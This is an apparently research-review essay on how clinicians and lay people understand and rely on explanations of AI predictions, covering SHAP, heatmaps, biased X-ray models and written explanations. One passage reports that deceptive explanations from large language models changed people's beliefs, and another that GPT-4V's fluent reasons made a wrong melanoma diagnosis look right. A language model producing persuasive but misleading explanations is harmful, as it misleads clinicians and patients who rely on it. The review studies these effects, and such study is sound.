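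Three of the clinicians worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that reads these scans. The others were four oncologists, three palliative care clinicians, an endocrinologist, a respiratory specialist and a radiotherapy specialist. The interviewer explained how to read the screen and asked whether they knew the features. Seven said they did, including all three from nuclear medicine, five said they knew some, and one said they did not. But only two, both from nuclear medicine, said the explanation would let them judge whether the model's output was valid. Ten said it would not, and one did not comment.

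Many of the clinicians who said they knew the features knew little more than the names. One admitted, "I recognize the name, but I don't know how they can be used", and could connect only the fat under the skin with cachexia. Another knew every listed feature but did not evaluate all the muscles in their own work. The researchers suspect that some participants overstated their knowledge because they felt tested by the interviewer. A doctor who knows what a pancreas is can still find it unfamiliar as a feature if they don't know what its size has to do with wasting.

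Suppose the screen shows that a small iliopsoas contributed 12% to the prediction. To judge that reason, a clinician would need to know the muscle's normal size for a patient of that age and build, and whether it shrinks early in cachexia or only later. Such measurements are technical, and some may be signs of early cachexia that medicine has not yet recognised. Even the nuclear medicine specialists would be unable to confirm those signs from experience, though they could more easily notice that a measurement looked wrong.

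Before they saw the screen, seven of the clinicians called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. They most often asked to see which features had gone into the decision, but most could not use this information when they were shown it. What clinicians ask for in advance is therefore a poor guide to which explanations they will be able to use, at least when they don't know what the features will be.

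The clinicians who treat these patients were among those who could not use the explanation. They also needed it, because several wanted to tell patients why they should start treatment. Nuclear medicine specialists could check the model's reasoning but do not normally treat the patients, and one said that colleagues mostly read only the conclusion of a scan report. An oncologist might therefore receive the model's result without the reasoning, even if someone else in the hospital had checked it.

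### Specialty, seniority and knowing why a feature matters

An oncologist could treat lung cancer for 30 years without measuring an iliopsoas muscle. The interviews support this explanation of the difference, although the sample was tiny. If the two clinicians who could use the model's explanation had been picked at random from the 13, the chance of both coming from nuclear medicine would have been 1 in 26. The researchers reported the answers by specialty, not by years of practice, so seniority may still matter within a specialty.

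To separate the effects of specialty and experience, researchers need junior and senior clinicians from each specialty. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* used this design for a model that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs hospital care, dividing ten clinicians by specialty and by whether they had at least ten years of experience. Each group had only two or three people, too few to distinguish differences between specialties from differences between individuals.

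A feature can be new to a prediction tool but familiar to the clinicians who use it. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* asked five clinicians to rate SHAP explanations of whether diabetes would go away after weight-loss surgery. The model used eating frequency and snacking, which standard scores such as DiaRem typically leave out. The clinicians gave the item about these features an average of 4.40, close to the 4.60 and 4.20 they gave items about well-established factors such as body mass index. Understanding why snacking might matter to a diabetic patient takes no specialist knowledge. Five people at one hospital can't establish how clinicians in general would react, but the contrast with the pancreas measurements is plausible.

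Clinicians can also know every feature in a chart but be unfamiliar with the chart itself. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several cardiovascular professionals found the labels on a SHAP chart unclear, and one did not know what a SHAP value was. After a brief explanation cleared this up, most found the chart intuitive. Many also felt that it agreed with their clinical experience. One had expected the blood marker NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, to be the most relevant feature. The cachexia interviewers also explained their screen, but an oncologist who has learned to read a chart may still not know what a small iliopsoas means.

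The cardiovascular professionals also asked for normal ranges beside the values. This simple addition might help an oncologist see that a measurement is unusually low, but it would not explain why a low value makes cachexia more likely.

### Adding a clinical explanation to SHAP

Hiding unfamiliar features from clinicians would also hide part of the model's reasoning, so it makes sense to try explaining the features first. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested a clinical explanation with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They used a decision-support system in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each form came with six written cases, and the researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice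 and fatigue.

The clinicians made a decision on each case before and after seeing the system's output. The researchers measured how far they moved toward its advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (system's advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon first orders two units of blood, the system advises six, and the surgeon changes the order to four. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the surgeon moved two of the four units toward the advice. It is 0 for a surgeon who ignores the advice and 1 for one who adopts it completely. The researchers called this acceptance, but it measures reliance because it records a change in a decision. Trust, satisfaction and usability came from standard questionnaires. The table gives averages over all 63 clinicians. The trust and satisfaction rows show total scores on different questionnaires, so they aren't comparable.

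| Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose when SHAP was added, and rose again when the clinical explanation was added to it. SHAP accounted for more than half of the total rise in trust, satisfaction and usability. Adding the clinical explanation affected decisions about as much as adding SHAP did (0.12 against 0.11), so explaining how the features relate to the patient may do more to change a doctor's order than the questionnaires suggest. However, nobody saw the clinical explanation without SHAP, so it is unclear whether the SHAP chart still contributed anything once the clinical explanation was there.

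Results varied widely between departments. Emergency doctors' weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 with the clinical explanation. Among doctors in surgical departments, it went from 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.58, which was not a statistically significant change, even though their satisfaction rose from 18.0 to 31.0. The groups were small, and the researchers tested for changes within each department but not for differences between departments.

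The explanations influenced senior doctors as well as junior ones. Faculty members, the most senior group, gave the result alone a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.51 among residents, who are still in training. With the full explanation, the weight rose to 0.73 in both groups.

None of these measures tested whether the clinicians understood the features better. Answers to the usability questionnaire suggest they may not have. On a five-point scale, agreement that they felt very confident using the system rose from 2.75 with the result alone to 3.49 with the full explanation, and agreement that they would like to use it frequently rose from 2.97 to 4.08. But agreement that they had needed to learn a lot before they could get going hardly changed, from 2.37 to 2.33. That question concerns the system as a whole, so a clinician could have understood the features better and still given the same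 answer.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure understanding, because a clinician who follows bad advice scores as highly as one who follows good advice. If an explanation helps clinicians understand a prediction, it should lower the weight of advice when the prediction is wrong. A direct test would ask them a question they could answer only if they understood the prediction, such as how the recommendation would change for a patient with a lower blood count. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) reports a more direct test of this kind, in which 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, each completed eight assessments of how well they understood SHAP values. But a clinician could read a SHAP value correctly without knowing why the feature matters.

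The blood-product experiment compared forms of explanation and did not compare familiar features with unfamiliar ones. It is therefore good evidence that clinicians respond to a clinical explanation, but not direct evidence that one would have helped the oncologists with the cachexia tool.

### Why "problems" can be a sign of praise

The most detailed test of explaining puzzling features used product reviews and people with no special expertise. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews by the words in them. Some of the most predictive words seemed to indicate the wrong sentiment. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicted a negative one, because customers mention fit mainly when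 a product doesn't fit.

The researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers who had experience of shopping online and writing reviews. Each worker judged four puzzling words, one at a time. They said whether the word suggested a positive or a negative review, listed ways a reviewer might use it in that sense, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50 got no help. The other five groups each had one or two of these tools:

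- a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- up to five common phrases containing the word for each sentiment, with sample reviews

Without help, the workers did no better than chance. They chose the right sentiment half the time, and they both chose it and said that the system should use the word in only a quarter of cases. The table shows where each of the other groups did significantly better.

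| Help provided | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and use of the word | Valid examples of the word in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Sample reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Workers who saw only the pie chart became more likely to accept that the word was strong evidence, but no more likely to give valid examples of how reviewers use it. They also didn't rate their tool as significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than workers without help did. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept superficially that a model is doing the right thing. Adding reviews or phrases to the chart raised all these ratings, though no combination made workers more confident in their judgments.

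The researchers chose only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse, so the correct answer to whether the system should use the word was always yes. Anything that made workers more inclined to agree would therefore have raised their scores. If the researchers had included some words that were predictive only by accident, the study would have shown whether the tools helped people tell good features from bad ones.

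The examples are a better but imperfect measure of understanding. An example counted as valid if it used the word in a way that suited product reviews and the sentiment the worker had chosen, even if that choice was wrong. Workers who saw common phrases could also repeat them as examples. Of the 3,447 answers, 3,030 gave only concrete examples, and about 12% offered a reason, such as that people complain about small parts but rarely praise them. Recognising that "no more problems" is praise shows some understanding of the word, but workers seldom had to explain the pattern.

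The phrases probably worked because they turned an unfamiliar feature into something the workers already knew. Any English speaker can see that "without any problems" is a compliment. An oncologist who reads that the pancreas shrinks early in cachexia (an invented explanation) has to take it on trust, though a nuclear medicine specialist might be able to check it. Explaining a feature may therefore help most when the expert already knows the underlying fact but hasn't connected it with the feature.

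### Checking a language model's guesses

Writing an explanation for every puzzling feature takes time, but language models can do it in seconds. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) used them to explain features that predict fake hotel reviews. In a set of 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake. The researchers gave four language models 30 predictive words and asked what patterns might explain them. Among other things, the models suggested that fake reviews use prominent place and brand names, and that they mention husbands and vacations to make an invented stay believable.

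Language models can produce plausible explanations for almost anything, so Qu and colleagues treated these as guesses to test. They asked each language model to sort the reviews into genuine and fake, with and without the suggested patterns. The patterns raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. This is a modest improvement, and the researchers tested all the patterns together, so a few good ones could have made up for others that were wrong. The words also came from the same reviews the models were sorting.

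In a second test, which avoided this last problem, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tried them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier that used the suggested patterns did better there than one that used only individual words, which makes the patterns more likely to be real. The result makes sense because someone inventing a stay in Houston is unlikely to write "Chicago" but may well name the city or the brand.

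In a separate human evaluation, the patterns also improved people's understanding of the cues in fake reviews. The intended users were ordinary readers of reviews, who lack the specialist knowledge to reject a bad explanation. The method could still be useful for clinical features. If someone suggests that torso fat matters because it falls early in cachexia, researchers can check this in patients from another hospital before showing the explanation to doctors.

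Even an explanation that passes this test may not describe how the model works. The original classifier treats the word "Chicago" as evidence that a review is fake, even when an honest reviewer names the city. A reader who learned only about the emphasis on brand names would not expect that mistake. Similarly, muscle size could be medically relevant, but the model could use it for another reason, such as a difference between two hospitals' scanners.

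### Persuasive explanations and better understanding

A clear written explanation tends to make people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text from a language model to visual explanations raised end users' own ratings of how well they understood an AI system's decisions and how much they trusted it. A wrong explanation that read equally well might have raised those ratings too. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

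People may also rely too much on a model because they understand its features. In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch compared features that education experts designed with features that software generated. Students trusted models with the expert-designed features more, at the risk of over-relying on them. The students were not domain experts, and a clinician might be more critical of a familiar-sounding feature that made no medical sense.

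When a feature is left unexplained, people make up their own reasons why it matters. Qu, Arguello and Wang cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted words in reviews at random, and participants invented wrong explanations for why those words were predictive. Explanations of a model's predictions can also lead people to believe that its features are causes in the real world. In another experiment, a reminder that AI systems find correlations, which are not necessarily causes, weakened this effect. Clinical explanations could easily include a similar reminder. For the cachexia tool, the reminder could read, "Low torso fat helps predict the syndrome but has not been shown to cause it."

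Researchers could test whether clinical explanations improve understanding by showing clinicians both real and accidental predictors, each with an equally fluent explanation. Clinicians who understood the explanations would accept more real predictors and fewer accidental ones. If they accepted more of both, the explanations would only have made the features more persuasive. Neither the blood-product experiment nor the review experiments included this comparison.

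A good explanation should sometimes make a doctor less willing to accept a feature. Qu, Arguello and Wang mention a model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, which puzzles any doctor who knows that asthma makes lung infections more dangerous. If the reason is that hospitals treat asthma patients sooner and more intensively, the pattern in the data is real, but a doctor who sent such a patient home because of the prediction would remove the care that had kept the risk low. An explanation that made this clear would help the doctor but score badly in a study that measured only acceptance.

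## Clinicians' decisions when the model relies on the wrong features

The doctors who judged highlighted X-rays were much less willing to recommend a model when its highlight was in the wrong place. But they were advising an imaginary company and had no patient to treat. A doctor making a diagnosis might dislike a model's explanation and still follow its answer. Acceptance is what experts say about a model, and reliance is how far their decisions follow its advice. Doctors' stated distrust of irrelevant features protects patients only if the doctors also rely on the model less.

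### A model that read age from the bones

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

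All the clinicians started with two cases without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The next six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Each clinician saw only one of three biased models. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists their rules. One model always predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Another always predicted a high likelihood of heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did the same for COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. For the other two diagnoses, clinicians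 saw the standard predictions.

The heatmaps revealed the model's bias, at least to someone who knew how to read them. The team had trained the model to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a pneumonia heatmap that highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. A clinician would expect it to highlight the lungs instead. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team considered these faults obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions.

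| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Clinicians who saw the biased model's heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only its predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point benefit would have offset less than two-thirds of the loss.

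According to The Hospitalist, the fall without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This would be expected if clinicians followed the models, because the models predicted disease for every patient who fitted their rule.

Jabbour's participants had a harder diagnosis to make than the doctors who rated highlighted X-rays, and more reason to want help. Those doctors already knew the diagnosis, so they lost nothing by rejecting a model. Pneumonia is also a believable diagnosis in an 82-year-old with failing lungs. A participant who found the heatmap strange could have blamed the heatmap and kept the prediction. That can be reasonable, since the accurate networks in the bird studies also produced poor heatmaps until the researchers averaged them.

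The study can't show whether clinicians would have reacted more strongly to a missed feature or an added one, because the biased heatmaps had both faults. It also took place online, with participants who were younger than average and who treat patients. Radiologists might have found the highlighted bones more significant.

### Good and bad explanations of right and wrong advice

In the respiratory study, biased predictions always came with misplaced heatmaps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included bad explanations of right advice and good explanations of wrong advice. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four formats: the model's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, and with both.

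A single classifier suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, though participants believed they were using four different models. They rated each finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

Three radiologists determined which suggestions were right and rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. The rating concerns the information an explanation contains, so it is closer to precision than to recall, and a heatmap that covered only half of a pneumonia might still score well. A high rating also does not mean that the explanation was faithful to the model.

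An explanation can be good even when the model's suggestion is wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung), but the radiologists rated its explanations highly. The explanations may have described real shadowing with another cause. Participants who saw them were more inclined to agree with the wrong suggestion.

Averaged over all the images, the four formats led to about the same accuracy. The differences appear when right and wrong suggestions are separated:

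- **Heatmaps:** Participants noticed more of the model's mistakes when the heatmap was poor. But a poor heatmap also put them off right suggestions, and a good one made wrong suggestions more convincing. In those two mismatched situations, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation.
- **Text:** When the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. If the text was also good, they agreed with the wrong suggestion 10.1 points more often than participants with no explanation. Their readiness to agree helped when a right suggestion had a poor explanation, where they were 6.6 points more accurate than with heatmaps.
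- **Both:** The combination worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone.

Kayser and colleagues report the combination's advantage over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another, though both seem to describe the same comparison. Several other differences were significant only at the 0.05 level, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

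Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which format protected them from mistakes. They ranked text first (average rank 1.85 out of 4), even though it left them most likely to accept a wrong suggestion. The combination came just behind (2.05), followed by no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps (3.11). They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same.

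Poor heatmaps seem to have helped here but not in the respiratory study. One possible reason is that Kayser's participants had to say, for every image, how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the model was right, which would have encouraged them to look at it. Jabbour's clinicians had a diagnosis to make and much more information to read. The two results may not conflict, since a benefit of four or five points would fit within Jabbour's interval.

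### Physicians and lay people diagnosing skin disease

Written explanations have become much easier to produce since these studies. In the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also analyse images. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. A trade report on the journal article, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same headline figures as the preprint.

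In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A classifier was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence either alone or with one kind of explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's written reasons. The table shows by how many points their accuracy changed.

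| What accompanied the prediction | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points overall, and showing the prediction alone raised it by 4.8, but this ranking depends on how often the model is right. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by about 4 points with written explanations and 3 with the prediction alone.

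The other experiment gave a much harder task to 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no list of options and no patient history. On average, the model was right for about 79% of the photographs. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without the model, and using it raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise made them resilient to the model's errors.

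This conclusion is much less secure because physicians were right only about 11.5% of the time at baseline, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Suppose a physician first diagnoses a rash as ringworm, then switches to psoriasis after the model suggests it, when the patient has Lyme disease. The physician has followed bad advice, but both diagnoses were wrong, so the accuracy score does not change. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

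The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes participants as deferential if all their correct final answers were for images the model also got right. If the model got two or three images wrong, a physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would also get them all wrong 69% to 78% of the time, so many independent physicians could look deferential. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help, so their chance of getting two such images wrong is only about 9%. The measure also partly guarantees the study's finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the advice.

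A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, provides better evidence for the effect of experience. The students relied more on the model, whether it was right or wrong. But the physicians' caution also reduced their accuracy. They put the right diagnosis first for only about a third of the photographs, even after seeing predictions from a model that was right for more than three-quarters. They may have been reluctant to follow the model in general, rather than especially good at spotting its mistakes.

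Written explanations helped the physicians less than the prediction alone did (17.7 points against 25.8), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages but not an established effect. Physicians who saw written explanations had a better sense of when they were right. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model.

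None of this tests how physicians respond to an unfamiliar feature. GPT-4V was also a separate model from the classifier, so its reasons could sound sensible whatever features the classifier had used. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the written explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was in fact somewhat irregular, so the explanation made the wrong diagnosis look right.

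### Why opinions and decisions can differ

Kayser's study compared opinions and decisions across formats, while *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compared them doctor by doctor. In the latter, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients they saw a model's suggestion, and for others they also saw which features had mattered most. The suggestions changed their prescriptions significantly, but adding the explanation had no further influence. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

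Jabbour and colleagues compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, so they could not tell why the heatmaps failed. Clinicians may have barely looked at them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested this by recording where 19 intensive-care physicians looked during simulated prescribing. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe suggestions than to safe ones, but no more attention to the explanations when the suggestions were unsafe.

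In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in simulated intensive care stopped unsafe suggestions more often than safe ones, though they let some unsafe ones through. They may not have needed the model's explanation to do this, since a doctor who knows that a dose is dangerous can reject it without reading the model's reasons. The explanation matters more when the advice is wrong but looks reasonable, as in the respiratory study.

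Kayser and colleagues timed each answer but did not track eye movements. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so they evidently spent some time on the explanations. They did not take significantly longer when an explanation was poor, which could mean that they missed its faults or saw them at once.

Clinicians may also fail to understand a heatmap. A heatmap that highlights the collarbones shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age. A label reading "bone density, a sign of age" would make the problem much clearer. Neither Kayser's study nor Xu's tested such labels. Both compared heatmaps with text, but the text was more persuasive as well as easier to read, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of heatmaps being hard to read.

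Research on melanoma suggests that more readable explanations can sometimes improve decisions. The explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* increased clinicians' trust in the system and in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The evidence for ordinary heatmaps is weaker. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. In a separate survey described in the review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps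 highly for trust and ease of understanding.

Doctors can be less critical of a model's explanation when its answer looks right. A good explanation can also make a wrong answer look right, an effect Kayser and colleagues tested by including good explanations of wrong suggestions. Xu and colleagues came close to testing it when they had dermatologists rate the quality of the explanations. In Rahman and colleagues' intensive-care interviews, a senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their view.

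Advice may influence doctors more if they see it before forming their own opinion. Of the three main studies, only Xu's tested this. In half of its conditions, participants decided before seeing the prediction and again afterwards. In the other half, they saw the prediction at the start, and it was then hidden while they reconsidered. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both physicians and lay people.

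Seeing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though the increase was not significant for any type of explanation. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, so each condition had only about 19 people, and the increase amounts to three or four physicians. The measure can also class physicians as deferential even if they never followed the model.

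## The mental effort of shorter explanations and new terms

The doctors in Kayser's X-ray study took about seven seconds longer per image when the model's suggestion came with a heatmap and text. Explanations evidently take effort, but the total time does not show why the doctors slowed down. A reader may slow down because there is more to read, a term is unfamiliar, or the explanation contradicts what they believe.

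An unfamiliar feature might take more effort than a missing one, because an expert has to work out why the pancreas, for example, is on a list, but has nothing to read about a feature that isn't there. A missing feature can still take effort. A clinician who expected to see creatinine may look it up in the patient's record and then wonder whether the model used it. Comparing the two would require measuring the effort each takes, and experiments have mostly measured the effort of dealing with something added.

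### Extra lines, new concepts and repeated terms

The most precise measurements come from lay people. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 crowdworkers for six experiments and analysed answers from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. The workers checked whether a recommendation for an alien agreed with the explanation shown beside it, in three experiments about recipes and three about medicines. The researchers chose aliens so that the workers couldn't rely on what they knew about food or drugs.

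In one recipe item, an alien is coughing at the weekend. The first line of the explanation introduces a new concept, "windy", for an alien that is coughing or checking the news. The last line matches a windy weekend with fruit and grains. A dictionary on the same screen lists grains such as rice, pasta and bagels. The worker has to combine all this to confirm that the recommended ingredients fit.

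Separate experiments varied the length of the explanation (2 to 10 lines), the number of new concepts (1 to 5) and how often terms recurred. The researchers also compared defining a concept, such as "windy", on its own line with writing out its meaning, such as "coughing or checking the news", wherever it applied. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time workers took and on their 1-to-10 rating of the explanation. Times are for correct answers only, and bold marks effects that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

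| Change to the explanation | Seconds, recipes | Seconds, medicines | Rating, recipes | Rating, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **+3.8** | **+3.3** | **−0.17** | **−0.19** |
| One more term in what a line recommends | +1.3 | +1.7 | **−0.19** | −0.03 |
| One more new concept | **+8.4** | **+4.6** | **−0.21** | −0.02 |
| Concepts written out, not defined separately | **−15.3** | **−11.8** | +0.30 | +0.37 |
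| One more repetition of terms | **+2.4** | +2.1 | **−0.18** | **−0.15** |

People took longer to process a new concept than an extra line, about twice as long for recipes and 1.4 times as long for medicines. They were also slower when concepts were defined separately than when they were written out, which surprised the researchers. Extra lines could account for most of that difference. Explanations in this experiment had three new concepts on average, so separate definitions added about three lines, which would take 10 or 11 seconds to process at the rates in the first row.

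Accuracy changed much less than response time, partly because the researchers had told workers to put accuracy before speed. In the medicine experiments, workers became slightly less accurate as explanations got longer and slightly more accurate as the explanations introduced more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may push people into slower, more careful thinking, in which case some of the extra time was useful.

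The follow-up *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) added two harder tasks, predicting the recommendation and saying whether it would change if one fact about the alien changed. New concepts added up to about 20 seconds to response times, greater length added about 10, and repetition added no more than a few. People again took longer when concepts were defined separately. Length had a statistically significant effect only for recipes, while new concepts slowed people down in both settings. The researchers recruited 900 people but kept only 367, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks fairly well.

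Workers in the 2018 experiments liked longer explanations less, but crowdworkers who rated learned rules about mushrooms tended to prefer longer ones. The two results are compatible because the mushroom raters only had to say which rule sounded more plausible, while the 2018 workers judging alien recipes had to use every explanation to get an answer.

These experiments support only half of the claim about unfamiliar additions and omissions. The "new" concepts were new to the explanation, but the explanation or the dictionary defined every term. Workers also needed every new concept to reach the answer, whereas an oncologist can skip a muscle measurement on a SHAP list. The shorter explanations left out nothing that workers needed or expected, so nobody spent time puzzling over an omission.

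### Removing details or grouping them

A designer can simplify an explanation by removing details or grouping them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared the two methods for explanations made of logical rules.

In the paper's example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it lives in water or mud. The first three flowers in the table come from the paper, and the fourth is invented.

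| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head compared with leaves | Full rule | Simplified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spiky | Water | Larger | Scent | Scent |
| 2 | Spiky | Mud | Smaller | No scent | No scent |
| 3 | Spiky | Sand | Larger | No scent | No scent |
| 4 (invented) | Smooth | Mud | Larger | No scent | Scent |

All three original flowers have spiky leaves, so the simplified rule leaves out spikiness because it doesn't help tell them apart. Water and mud both lead to "needs water", so the rule groups them as "water or mud". Theresulting rule, which gives the right answer for all three flowers, is that a flower has a scent if it lives in water or mud and its head is larger than its leaves.

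The fourth flower shows the risk of the simplified rule. It has no scent because its leaves are smooth and the full rule requires spiky ones, but someone who had learned the simplified rule would expect it to have a scent. The model uses spikiness, so by that standard the simplified rule misses a feature. Leaving it out is harmless only while every flower people meet has spiky leaves. Grouping water with mud loses less, because the full rule treats them the same way.

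To measure the effects on people, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. They learned rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new examples without explanations. Nineteen people saw the full explanations, 19 saw explanations with details grouped, 15 with details removed, and 44 with both changes.

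Grouping improved understanding. People who saw grouped details classified the new examples more accurately than people who saw the full explanations (p = 0.009), and so did people who saw explanations with both grouping and removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removal reduces effort, which they measured by answer time, but the evidence for this is less direct. People who saw both changes answered faster than those who saw the full explanations (p = 0.018) and those who saw only grouped details (p = 0.017). The second comparison suggests that removal saves time once details are grouped. However, the paper reports no significant time saving for removal alone, perhaps because that group had only 15 people. Neither change made participants significantly more confident or led them to rate the explanations as more useful.

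Unlike in the alien experiments, the explanations were no longer on the screen during the test, so the answer times measured how quickly people applied a rule they remembered and did not include time spent reading it. That may be the more relevant measure for a clinician who learns how a tool works and then uses it for months.

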